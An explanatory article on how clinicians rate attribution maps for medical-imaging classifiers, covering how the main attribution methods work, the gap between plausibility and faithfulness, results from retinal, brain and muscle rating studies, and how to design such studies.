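# Expert ratings of attribution maps in medical imaging: agreement, observer bias and clinicians' trust

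## Attribution maps and what it means to rate one

An attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, is a coloured overlay on a medical image. It scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to an AI model's output, usually a diagnosis, and shows high scores in a strong colour such as red. Researchers often ask clinicians to rate these maps, then recommend the attribution method (the algorithm that computes the maps) whose maps were rated highest. What these ratings measure depends on how the maps are produced, starting with the classifier.

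### From a scan to class scores

Most of the classifiers that attribution maps accompany are convolutional neural networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard design. The image enters as a grid of pixel values. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each a patch of learned weights, across the grid. Every filter produces a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the image resembles the filter. The network then sets negative values to zero (a step called ReLU, for rectified linear unit) and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. The next layer does the same to the feature maps of the layer before. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, an image of 224 by 224 pixels meets 96 filters in the first layer and four more such layers after it, and comes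 out as 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 cells. The last layers combine those 9,216 numbers into one score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a final formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Developers train the network by feeding it labelled images, comparing its probabilities with the labels, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each label applies to the whole image ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"), so nothing in training directs the network to the lung. It can learn to use any pattern that correlates with the label.

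### Four ways to compute a map

An attribution method takes a trained network, one image and one class, and returns a score for each pixel or region. The methods fall into four families.

Gradient methods are the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model in which the class score is just a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ it behaves roughly as if it were, and the derivative of the score plays the part of the weight:

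$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the map's value at row $i$ and column $j$ of a greyscale image. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The map highlights the pixels that would need the least change to move the score the most, which are not quite the same as the pixels that produced the score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tested a version with squared derivatives on images of handwritten digits in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, and it assigned a considerable share of the importance to the image border, which contained no information.

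A second family keeps the backward pass but changes its rules. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, works like this:

1. Run the image forward through the network and record which ReLU units received a negative input.
2. Send a signal back from the unit of interest, for instance the score for one class.
3. At each ReLU, set the signal to zero if the recorded input was negative or if the returning signal itself is negative.
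4. Display whatever reaches the pixels.

Springenberg and colleagues state that guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient. They argued for it on the grounds that it gave sharper pictures than earlier techniques. But when Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog in *Grad-CAM*, the map for "cat" was almost identical to the map for "dog". A map that hardly changes with the diagnosis is weak evidence about why the model preferred one diagnosis to another.

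Deep Taylor decomposition, the method of Montavon and colleagues, also works backwards, but it treats the class score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and shares it out layer by layer. For layers whose inputs are never negative, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ij}^+$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer (negative weights count as zero), and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has to pass down. Say unit $j$ holds a relevance of 6 and received positive contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below. Those two get 4 and 2. Nothing leaks away, so the pixel scores are never negative and add up to the class score.

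Meeting both conditions does not guarantee a good map, as Montavon and colleagues themselves show. A map that spreads the class score evenly over every pixel meets both conditions for every image, but it is a uniform colour and carries no information about where anything is.

Class activation maps stop the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, namely the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and drops negative values:

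$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

These maps do differ between "cat" and "dog", but they are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, each map has 14 by 14 cells. When the map is stretched over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, so the smooth blob that a clinician sees cannot trace the outline of a small lesion. The maps also drop negative values, so they never show evidence against the diagnosis.

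Perturbation methods alter the image, not the inside of the network. The oldest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and plotted how far the probability of the correct class dropped at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball with it.

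Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so it can miss two regions that stand in for each other. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deals with this by averaging over combinations. For an image cut into a set $F$ of $M$ regions, the score of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

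where $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. Two regions are enough to see how it works. Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.80. With only the lungs visible it gives 0.14, with only the edge of the film 0.78, and with neither 0.10. The lungs add 0.04 if they come first and 0.02 if they come second, so their score is 0.03. The edge adds 0.68 or 0.66, so it scores 0.67. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

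Twenty regions would already need over a million combinations, so in practice SHAP estimates the scores from a sample. Most models cannot accept an image with a hole in it, so a hidden region has to be filled, for example with grey, the average of the neighbouring pixels, or an average over other images. Lundberg and Lee prove that their formula is the only additive one with three desirable properties, but the proof assumes that the way of hiding a region has already been chosen, so a different filler may produce a different map.

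### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

A map can be good in three different ways. One is plausibility, which is how well the map matches what a clinician expects to matter. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, define it as the user's assessment of how well the explanation agrees with prior knowledge of the task. Researchers measure it by asking clinicians for ratings, or by having them mark the disease on the image and calculating how much the map and the marking overlap. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

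Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what the model used to reach its output. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) call this fidelity in *Evaluating Explainability*, a proposal from US Food and Drug Administration staff, and warn against confusing it with the model's accuracy. A map can be perfectly faithful even when the model is wrong about the patient.

A map is useful if it helps someone do the clinical task. Lago and colleagues suggest comparing how well or how fast clinicians perform the task with and without the map.

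The first two are easy to confuse because they coincide in a good model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) treats them as independent properties. It cites Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a plausible explanation as one that convinces, "regardless of whether the model was correct or whether the interpretation is faithful".

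### A classifier that reads the hospital marker

An invented case shows how much the two can differ. A developer trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A admits very sick patients, and its technicians place a small metal letter at the edge of every film. Hospital B mostly screens healthy people and uses no letter. Most films with the letter are therefore labelled "pneumonia", and the letter is much easier to detect than a faint opacity (the whitish patch that pneumonia leaves in the lung). The trained classifier relies on the letter and hardly at all on the lungs. It could be the classifier in the SHAP example, whose pneumonia probability falls from 0.80 to 0.78 when the lungs are covered and to 0.14 when the edge is covered.

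Now suppose a patient at hospital A does have pneumonia, with an opacity low in the right lung. The classifier correctly outputs "pneumonia", and a clinician receives an attribution map to rate.

If the map highlights the metal letter, it is faithful but implausible. The clinician gives it a very low score because the letter is no sign of disease, yet a careful hospital that saw this map would not buy the software. Lago and colleagues describe a similar classifier, which separates sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the image. They nevertheless recommend checking a method's plausibility before its fidelity, and showing clinicians only methods that pass both checks. If the classifier is flawed, checking plausibility first risks discarding the method that exposed the flaw.

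Suppose instead the map highlights the opacity. The map is then plausible but unfaithful, and it gets a high score. A method could produce such a map by responding to bright structures in the image, regardless of how the network uses them. The clinician concludes that the software has found the pneumonia. When a patient with the same opacity comes to hospital B, where there is no letter, the classifier misses it.

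A map that highlights the heart would be neither plausible nor faithful, so a low score is appropriate. But the letter map also got a low score, so a reader can't tell from the two ratings which map exposed the fault and which is wrong.

No map of this classifier's output on this film can be both plausible and faithful. The developer would first have to change the model, for example by cropping the edges off all the films and retraining until the output depends on the opacity. A map that highlights the opacity would then be both, though it may be identical to the misleading map from the old classifier.

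### What a rater can and cannot see

Because those two maps are identical, a clinician cannot tell by looking which one is faithful to its model. The difference lies entirely in the two networks, which the clinician does not see. A rater can judge plausibility with the image, the map and medical training, but judging faithfulness requires altering the image or the network's weights and recording what happens to the output and the map. Jin and colleagues state that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people have no access to the model's internal decision process.

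Their own study openly asked six neurosurgeons to judge plausibility instead, by rating how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. The images were brain tumour scans made with several MRI settings. One surgeon gave a map 75 out of 100, saying that it located the tumour very well on the setting called FLAIR but should have given priority to T1C, the scan with contrast agent. That is a sensible clinical preference, but if the network did depend mostly on FLAIR, the surgeon marked the map down for showing this correctly.

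Clinicians can catch a bad model by noticing that its maps highlight the letter on film after film, but only if the maps are faithful. An odd-looking map means that either the model or the map is flawed, and examining the map more closely won't show which.

Even a faithful attribution map shows where a network detected something but not what it detected, so the rater has to guess at the feature. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show three faces that a network had sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60 and over. All three maps highlight the eyes. A further analysis of the network's internal features linked the youngest prediction to large irises and the oldest to heavy wrinkles, but the maps don't show this difference. In *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image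 Analysis*, Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) list the same limitation for medical images. A radiologist who sees colour over an opacity will naturally think of pneumonia, but the network may have responded to a rib edge in the same spot.

### Why researchers ask clinicians at all

Attribution maps in medical imaging are meant for clinicians. Salahuddin and colleagues describe the purpose of AI in this field as helping clinicians work more efficiently and accurately, not replacing them, and a map that clinicians can't understand won't help with that, however faithful it is. Developers have often left clinicians out. Among 102 works that proposed or applied explanation methods in medical imaging, Jin and colleagues found that 35% evaluated the explanations by computational metrics alone, 8% through a study with physicians, and 5% by both. The methods themselves mostly come from work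 on everyday photographs, where anyone can check whether a map highlights the right object.

Few people can tell whether an attribution map highlights the right part of a brain scan, so researchers need raters who know what disease looks like. Clinicians also know things about reading images that a developer would not think to ask about. One neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of the reading time on the T1C scan and about 2% on each of the others. Jin and colleagues found no existing metric that accounted for this habit of ranking the scans, so they built one. It scores a map on each scan separately and gives more weight to the scans that matter more to the model's performance.

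## What clinicians rated highly in retinal, brain and other images

Eye clinicians were among the first to compare many attribution methods side by side. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) showed 14 eye clinicians maps from 13 methods, all computed for the same classifier and scans. The panel liked Deep Taylor decomposition best. Later panels, with other images and classifiers, preferred different methods, and some liked none of the maps.

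### Thirteen methods on the same retinal scans

The images were optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The classifier sorted them into four classes: choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina), diabetic macular oedema (swelling from leaked fluid), drusen (small deposits under the retina) and normal eyes. Singh and colleagues trained it on 84,000 scans, and it classified 993 of 1,000 test scans correctly. They then computed a map with every method for each of 20 scans per disease. Ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists, with a median of five years' experience in retinal diagnosis, scored the maps from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully relevant).

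Deep Taylor had the highest median rating, 3.85, followed by guided backpropagation with 3.29. SHAP, run twice with different sets of background images, scored 3.26 and 3.23. Most of the other methods scored between 2.3 and 2.6, including integrated gradients (2.50), which earlier work on retinal images had often relied on. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients over a series of images running from a blank one to the actual scan. Occlusion came last with 1.71.

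The researchers normalised these scores because some people mark strictly and others generously. They subtracted each clinician's own average and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 5. This makes the clinicians' scores comparable, but it also removes their overall opinion of the maps. A clinician who gave every map two points fewer would end up with the same normalised scores. Deep Taylor's score of 3.85 therefore means that the panel preferred it to the alternatives, not that the panel found its maps 77% relevant.

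Scores for the same method also varied widely around the median. SHAP had a large cluster of scores near 4, higher than Deep Taylor's median, but a second group near 2.5 pulled its own median down. The method the study lists as Saliency had one cluster around 3.25, from maps that covered much of the lesion, and another around 1.75, from maps that missed it. Its median of 2.61 was higher than that of integrated gradients, but Singh and colleagues still considered it less suitable because the scores for integrated gradients stayed close to the middle. Someone choosing a method for a clinic may well agree, since a method that sometimes produces very good maps and sometimes misses the lesion is hard to work with.

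*Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (Singh, Jothi Balaji and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the study, also reports a survey of the panel after the rating. Eleven of the 14 clinicians said they would prefer to have an explainable system assisting them in practice, and one ophthalmologist called it "a definite boon" for mass screening and telemedicine. The question was about explainable systems in general, and the clinicians had just seen maps of very uneven quality, so their answers aren't an endorsement of any one method. All 14 also wanted a picture of the retina with the position of the scan marked on it, which no attribution method supplies.

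### A map of what is unusual in the scan

Some newer classifiers are transformers. A transformer cuts the image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates the tokens at each layer with information from other patches. A map can be built from any of several signals inside the transformer, and different signals can give quite different maps for the same diagnosis.

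Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, compared attribution methods in two rounds. They trained a transformer to recognise five retinal diseases and normal eyes, and it correctly classified 91.8% of scans from an outside clinic. In the first round, one ophthalmologist and one AI specialist from the research team scored 100 maps from each of 12 candidate methods and variants, using a 0 to 4 scale for visual quality and anatomical plausibility. They were told to mark a map down if it spread outside the retinal layers, highlighted the background or looked diffuse.

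Three methods went through to the second round:

- Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps in a more elaborate way. It scored 3.04 in the screening.
- CGFM (cosine-grad fusion map), which merges a Grad-CAM map with a map of how much each token differs from the rest of the image. Its best version scored 3.20.
- TRAST (token contrast map), which scored 3.32. Maliagkani and colleagues invented it themselves.

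TRAST works as follows:

1. Run the scan through the network and record the tokens at four depths, in the first two and the last two blocks of layers.
2. At each depth, pool all the tokens of the image into one global vector $g$.
3. Compare every token $t_i$ with $g$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and invert the result. Apart from rescaling, the score of patch $i$ is
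$$d_i = 1 - \frac{t_i \cdot g}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$
4. Arrange the scores on a grid to get one map per depth. Average the two early maps, average the two late maps, and add the two averages with more weight on the late one.
5. Rescale the sum to run from 0 to 1 and stretch it to the size of the scan.

Say an image has four patches. Three of them have the token (1, 0), and the fourth, which lies on a lesion, has (0, 1). The average token is (0.75, 0.25). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 to the three ordinary tokens and 0.32 to the lesion token, so the ordinary patches score 0.05 and the lesion patch scores 0.68. After rescaling, the lesion patch has a value of 1 and the other patches have 0.

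The method assumes that the patches that stand out from the rest of the image are the ones that matter for the diagnosis. The lesion often stands out in a diseased eye, so a TRAST map has a good chance of highlighting it. But the calculation doesn't use class scores, so a given scan would have the same map for "drusen" as for "macular hole". Replacing the final layers, which turn the tokens into a diagnosis, would not change the map either.

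In the second round, 21 ophthalmologists (seven retina specialists, seven generalists and seven residents) looked at ten scans, two for each of the five diseases. Next to each scan they saw the three maps, in random order, and rated how well the highlighted regions agreed with the AI's diagnosis, from 0 (no agreement) to 4 (very high agreement). They didn't know that one of the methods was new. TRAST had the highest mean rating, 2.49, followed by Grad-CAM++ with 1.67 and CGFM with 1.41. The ophthalmologists gave 61% of the TRAST maps a 3 or a 4, compared with 24% of the Grad-CAM++ maps and about 20% of the CGFM maps. TRAST's lead over both was statistically significant, while the gap between the other two could be due to chance. Retina specialists rated Grad-CAM++ somewhat higher than the others did, but the three groups did not differ significantly on any method.

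All three methods scored above 3 in the screening, but two of them then scored below 1.7 with the panel. The raters, scans and question all differed. The screeners judged whether a map was tidy and stayed on the retina, which a map can do while highlighting the wrong part of the retina. The panel judged whether the map fitted a particular diagnosis.

Maliagkani and colleagues state that their results assess only clinical plausibility, and that a preference for a map does not confirm that it represents the model's decision process. They did not test the maps by altering the scan or the network. The caveat matters more than usual because of how TRAST works.

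### Brain tumours, and whether a poor map warns of a wrong diagnosis

A classifier that gets 99.3% of scans right leaves hardly any wrong diagnoses to study. Jin and colleagues built one that was right less often, about 88% of the time. It graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as low-grade or high-grade from four MRI sequences.

Six neurosurgeons rated the maps. Five were residents and one was a fellow, with about three years in the specialty on average. They first learned how accurate the model was, then watched the three-dimensional maps slice by slice as videos, for one patient whom the model had graded correctly and one whom it had graded wrongly. Jin and colleagues report the ratings of 16 methods on a scale from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly altered copies of an image, had the highest mean at 0.7. Guided backpropagation, occlusion, the plain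 gradient and DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image) all had means of 0.6. Six methods scored 0.1 or less.

Grad-CAM scored 0.0, partly because it could not show surgeons different evidence on different MRI sequences. The network merged the four sequences in its first layer, and Grad-CAM takes its map from the last convolutional layer, where the sequences are no longer separate. The researchers therefore had to copy one coarse map onto all four.

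Five of the six neurosurgeons also said they would look at such a map "when I doubt about the prediction from AI", and five said they would use it to verify the AI's decisions. These were the two most common answers. For maps to help with such checks, those of wrong predictions would have to look worse than those of right ones.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the plausibility of a map differs between right and wrong predictions. The surgeons had scored maps for only two patients, too few to answer this, so the researchers used a computed stand-in for plausibility, their MSFI metric, on the test patients. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions. But the two sets of scores overlapped so much that someone looking at a single map could not have told which set it came from, and Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods met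 the requirement.

Their evidence is indirect. The metric correlated only moderately with the surgeons' average ratings (0.43), so a surgeon might notice warning signs that it doesn't measure, or overlook differences that it does. Still, the result is worrying because the researchers also observed that doctors tended to assume a map was completely faithful, and to accept or reject the model's suggestion depending on whether the map looked plausible. If right and wrong predictions come with similar-looking maps, that habit will lead doctors to reject some correct diagnoses and accept some wrong ones.

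### Panels that disliked the maps

Clinicians usually view attribution maps favourably, though two recent panels were much less impressed. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They found that attribution maps tended to be associated with better clinician perceptions, but the effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear.

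Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, showed five maps to seven radiologists with between one and nine years of experience. The maps were for muscle MRI scans of patients with distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle diseases. The classifier got 94.8% of scans right in cross-validation. The researchers had designed it partly to produce better maps, by combining one network that captures the whole image with another that captures small local details. In a satisfaction questionnaire, none of the radiologists agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said that they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

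Abbaspour Onari and colleagues wanted the maps to cover the full range of quality, so these radiologists saw weaker maps than a panel shown only the best examples would. The share of a map's highlighting that fell on muscle a senior radiologist had marked as diseased ranged from 6% in the worst map to 80% in the best. Even the best map drew complaints about surplus highlights and incomplete coverage. Some of the radiologists may have complained because they disagreed with the senior radiologist about where the disease was. Two of them had marked regions that contained almost none of that map's highlighting.

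In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed the larger panel, 47 neurosurgeons, about an AI system that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw one still frame with the outlines on it and five kinds of additional information, shown one at a time. A certainty map, which colours each part of an outline by the system's confidence in it, had the highest mean satisfaction score, 4.18. The attribution map had the lowest, 3.62, although this was not significantly lower than the next two scores. The surgeons then ranked all five displays together with the plain outlines, and the attribution map did not rank significantly higher than the outlines alone.

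A surgeon with an instrument next to an artery wants to know if the outline is in the right place. An attribution map doesn't show this. One participant said, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". The certainty map did address this problem, and participants said it showed them where to take extra care.

However, Khan and colleagues drew the colours in all of these displays by hand in an image editor, choosing plausible values, because they wanted opinions on each idea separate from any particular algorithm. Their result therefore counts against giving surgeons attribution maps for this task, but it doesn't show which attribution methods are better. One surgeon complained that the map concentrated on the most obvious boundaries and neglected the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous. But the researchers had chosen where to put the colour,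 and a computed map might have highlighted different areas.

### What raters reward

The clinicians in the OCT study said they preferred Deep Taylor because it covered the lesion better. They noticed that nearly all the methods mainly traced the boundaries of the diseased area. The exception, SHAP, also highlighted the inside of a swelling, but only parts of it, which lowered its ratings. Singh and colleagues judged SHAP the most precise method on drusen, the smallest of the three lesions, because most of the others also highlighted regions outside the deposits. The clinicians still preferred Deep Taylor there, with a median rating of 3.99 against about 3.55 for SHAP. They seem to have objected more to gaps in the highlighting of a lesion than to some highlighting outside it.

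Colour in the wrong place does count against a map if it is far enough from anything relevant. In the study by Maliagkani and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ produced the sharpest maps of the three methods but left scattered spots in places unrelated to the disease. TRAST's maps were blurrier but stayed on the relevant anatomy, which the researchers think is why TRAST won. That is their own interpretation of the maps, and they don't report any reasons from the ophthalmologists. The muscle radiologists, however, made the same complaint: "Too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest". They also called some maps "very broad and generic", so a broader highlight isn't always better. On a thin band of retina, a broad highlight still points to the disease. On the muscle scans, disease usually affects only one or two muscle groups in a slice, so a broad highlight takes in a lot of healthy tissue,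 and in one case it extended beyond the chest.

Several methods give some pixels negative scores, which mark evidence against the diagnosis, and Singh and colleagues displayed these in blue. Some clinicians found the blue speckle distracting, especially in the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method closely related to Deep Taylor that scored only 2.50. The researchers could have removed the blue but kept it to compare the original outputs. Deep Taylor never produces negative scores, so part of its lead may be due to a cleaner picture. That can't explain the whole lead, because the method listed as Saliency has no negative scores either and reached only 2.61. In a pilot study by Jin and colleagues, users also struggled to make sense of negative values, and the researchers left these values out of their evaluation.

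Raters also give higher scores to maps that match the way they read images themselves. One of the muscle radiologists wrote, "I would have expected the red area to be more symmetrical". Comparing both sides of the body is good practice for a radiologist, but a classifier might well base its diagnosis on one leg, and a faithful map would then be asymmetrical. Clinicians will probably also score a map higher if it fills in a whole swelling, even if the network needed only the edge to recognise it.

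None of these qualities depends on the classifier. Guided backpropagation ranked second in the OCT study, even though Singh and colleagues themselves warn that it acts as an edge detector and does not reveal the model's decision process. Retinal disease produces many edges, including the border of a swelling and the bumps that drusen push up in the layer above them.

### Why no method wins everywhere

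The OCT panel and the brain MRI panel both rated eight of the same methods. Their scores are on different scales, so only the order of methods within each column can be compared.

| Method | OCT, 14 eye clinicians (median, 0 to 5) | Brain MRI, 6 neurosurgeons (mean, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 3.29 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.50 | 0.5 |
| Input times gradient | 2.50 | 0.1 |
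| DeepLIFT | 2.47 | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.47 | 0.7 |
| Gradient | 2.44 | 0.6 |
| Deconvolution | 2.32 | 0.4 |
| Occlusion | 1.71 | 0.6 |

Guided backpropagation did well with both panels. Occlusion went from last place to joint second. Integrated gradients and input times gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, had the same median rating on the retinal scans but very different ones on the brain scans. Deep Taylor and TRAST, the top-rated methods in the two retinal studies, are missing from the table because Jin and colleagues tested neither. None of these studies compared the two with each other, so neither can be called the best method for OCT.

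Occlusion depends heavily on its settings, which differed so much between two studies that they were really using different procedures. Singh and colleagues slid a window 64 pixels wide over every scan, whatever the size of the lesion. That window is coarse for small deposits like drusen, and the method got the same poor median rating, 1.71, for all three diseases. Jin and colleagues tried several window sizes before choosing one, covered one MRI sequence at a time, and filled the covered area with random values that matched the brightness of the scan. Each map took over 16 minutes to compute, compared with under two seconds for guided backpropagation.

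The choice of network also limited how some attribution methods could be run. Singh and colleagues could not run the newer version of DeepLIFT on their network, so they used an older one, which scored below average. Maliagkani and colleagues' transformer had so many feature maps that they ran Score-CAM, which masks the image with one feature map at a time, on only 64 of them. Score-CAM came last in their screening with a score of 1.29, but it's hard to know whether raters disliked the method itself or the results of using so few maps.

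Even with one network and fixed settings, ratings varied by disease. Deep Taylor's median was 3.99 for drusen but 3.48 for macular oedema. CGFM averaged 1.98 on drusen, ahead of Grad-CAM++, but only 0.88 on macular holes. TRAST had the best average for each of the five diseases, but it did not score highest on every scan. Four of the ophthalmologists later rated 20 more scans, and Grad-CAM++ scored higher than TRAST on five of them. Two of the five showed macular oedema, two showed macular holes and one showed drusen. A hospital that mostly sees one disease should therefore look at the scores for that disease before the overall ranking.

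The clinicians also answered different questions. The eye clinicians in the first study rated relevance, those in the second rated agreement with the AI's diagnosis, and the neurosurgeons rated how closely a map matched their clinical judgement. When the diagnosis is correct, these ratings probably measure much the same thing. But if a classifier mistakes macular oedema for drusen and the map highlights the swelling, a clinician could reasonably call the map relevant, since the swelling is the disease, and also say that it doesn't agree with the diagnosis of drusen.

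Some of the differences in ranking may be due to chance. Ud Din and colleagues' review rates studies with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias and those with 10 to 19 as having a moderate risk, though they admit these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the brain and muscle panels are high-risk and the first OCT panel is moderate. Having more raters doesn't make up for having few images. The 21 ophthalmologists rated ten scans, and the 47 surgeons looked at a single frame. The neurosurgeons rated maps from two patients, so one tumour that happened to suit occlusion could account for that method's high score.

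## Planning a rating study: question, cases, panel, scale and display

Researchers choose the question, cases, panel, scale and display before any clinician sees a map, and each choice can change which attribution method is rated highest.

### The question

The retinal and brain panels rated relevance, agreement with the AI's diagnosis or match with their clinical judgement. Other researchers ask about trust, clarity or usefulness.

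The wording matters most when the diagnosis is wrong. Filvantorkaman, Piri and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, trained a classifier to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI. One of their patients had a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, and the classifier called it a glioma. The Grad-CAM++ map still lay mostly on the tumour. Its intersection over union with the expert marking was 0.75, the second-highest of the five cases they list. Here are scores that a radiologist might reasonably give such a map (the scores are invented):

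| Question | Score, 1 to 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How relevant is the map? | 5 | The colour is on the tumour |
| Does it match your clinical judgement? | 4 | The radiologist would also look at where the tumour meets the membrane |
| Is it consistent with the AI's diagnosis? | 1 | The highlighted tumour looks like a meningioma, not a glioma |
| Do you trust the prediction? | 1 | The diagnosis is wrong |
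| Is the map clear? | 5 | It shows one compact spot |

"Relevant" is the vaguest of these words because a rater can take it to mean relevant to the disease or to the model's decision. An instruction such as "judge where the colour is, not whether you agree with the diagnosis" helps, but the answers don't measure faithfulness, however the question is worded.

Real ratings also shift with the question, though less. The five radiologists in Filvantorkaman and colleagues' study rated the explanation's usefulness 4.4 out of 5 on average, and how well the map highlighted the expected region 4.0. The whole gap comes from two radiologists who each scored the region one point lower than usefulness. The radiologists also saw a written rule next to some of the maps, such as "midline, under 1 cm², suggests a pituitary tumour", so the usefulness score isn't for the map alone.

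The same article describes a second pair of questions, one about trust in the prediction and one about how "clear and clinically meaningful" the explanation was. The question about the explanation combines two questions, so a radiologist who finds a map clear but clinically worthless has no good way to answer it.

Asking clinicians to rate a map's clarity is a poor way to find out whether they understand it. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists worked with six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them. A short task, such as asking clinicians what the blue areas mean, would show more about their understanding than a rating.

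For plausibility, it's better to split the question. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists compared maps with CT scans and commented on three points:

- whether the marked regions corresponded to the tumour
- whether the map missed any worrying region
- whether it highlighted irrelevant features

Asking three questions about each map separates gaps in the highlighting from highlighting in the wrong place. The eye clinicians who preferred Deep Taylor seem to have minded gaps more than misplaced highlighting, but a single relevance score can only suggest this. Three questions also take more time, because raters must give three times as many answers. A study with many methods may have to ask one overall question about every map and the detailed questions about a subset.

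### The cases

A random sample of cases from an accurate classifier contains almost no mistakes. Singh and colleagues' test set had 750 scans of diseased eyes, and the model misclassified five of them. If they had drawn their 60 diseased scans at random, the expected number of errors would have been

$$60 \times \frac{5}{750} = 0.4$$

and there would have been about a two-in-three chance of drawing none at all. To expect ten errors they would have needed 1,500 scans, twice as many as the test set held.

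Wrong predictions matter because they are where a map could help most. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study said they would consult a map when they doubted the AI. An attribution method that always highlights the lesion, whatever diagnosis the model gives, would get excellent ratings on 60 correct predictions, and no one would notice that its maps never reveal an error. The meningioma map highlighted the lesion even though the diagnosis was wrong.

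Using a less accurate model adds few wrong predictions to a small random sample. Maliagkani and colleagues' classifier got about 25 of 306 outside scans wrong. At the error rates they report for each disease, a random draw of two scans for each of five diseases would contain about one wrong prediction. They don't report how many their ten scans contained. They recommend that researchers using weaker models, or models that fail on particular diseases, evaluate the maps for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

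The simplest way to compare ratings for correct and incorrect predictions is to sort the test cases into those two groups and draw at random from each. Jin and colleagues did so, but with only one patient in each group, a difference in ratings could be due to the wrong prediction or to anything else about that patient. Twenty or thirty patients per group would be much safer. If the test set doesn't contain that many errors, researchers can run the classifier on scans from another hospital to look for more.

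Once a study includes extra errors, its overall average rating no longer represents ordinary use. If a method's maps average 4 on correct predictions and 2 on wrong ones, the overall average is 3 in a sample that is half errors, but 3.99 at the error rate of Singh and colleagues' model. Researchers should therefore report the two groups separately. If they also want a single figure for daily practice, they should weight each group by how common it is there.

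The kind of error matters too. Singh and colleagues' model misclassified five scans of diseased eyes, each time mistaking one disease for another. It also labeled two normal eyes as having drusen, but the panel rated only scans of diseased eyes, so the raters could not have seen a map of a false alarm. Those maps also need a different question, because a normal retina has no lesion to cover and the rater can only say whether the highlighted area looks abnormal.

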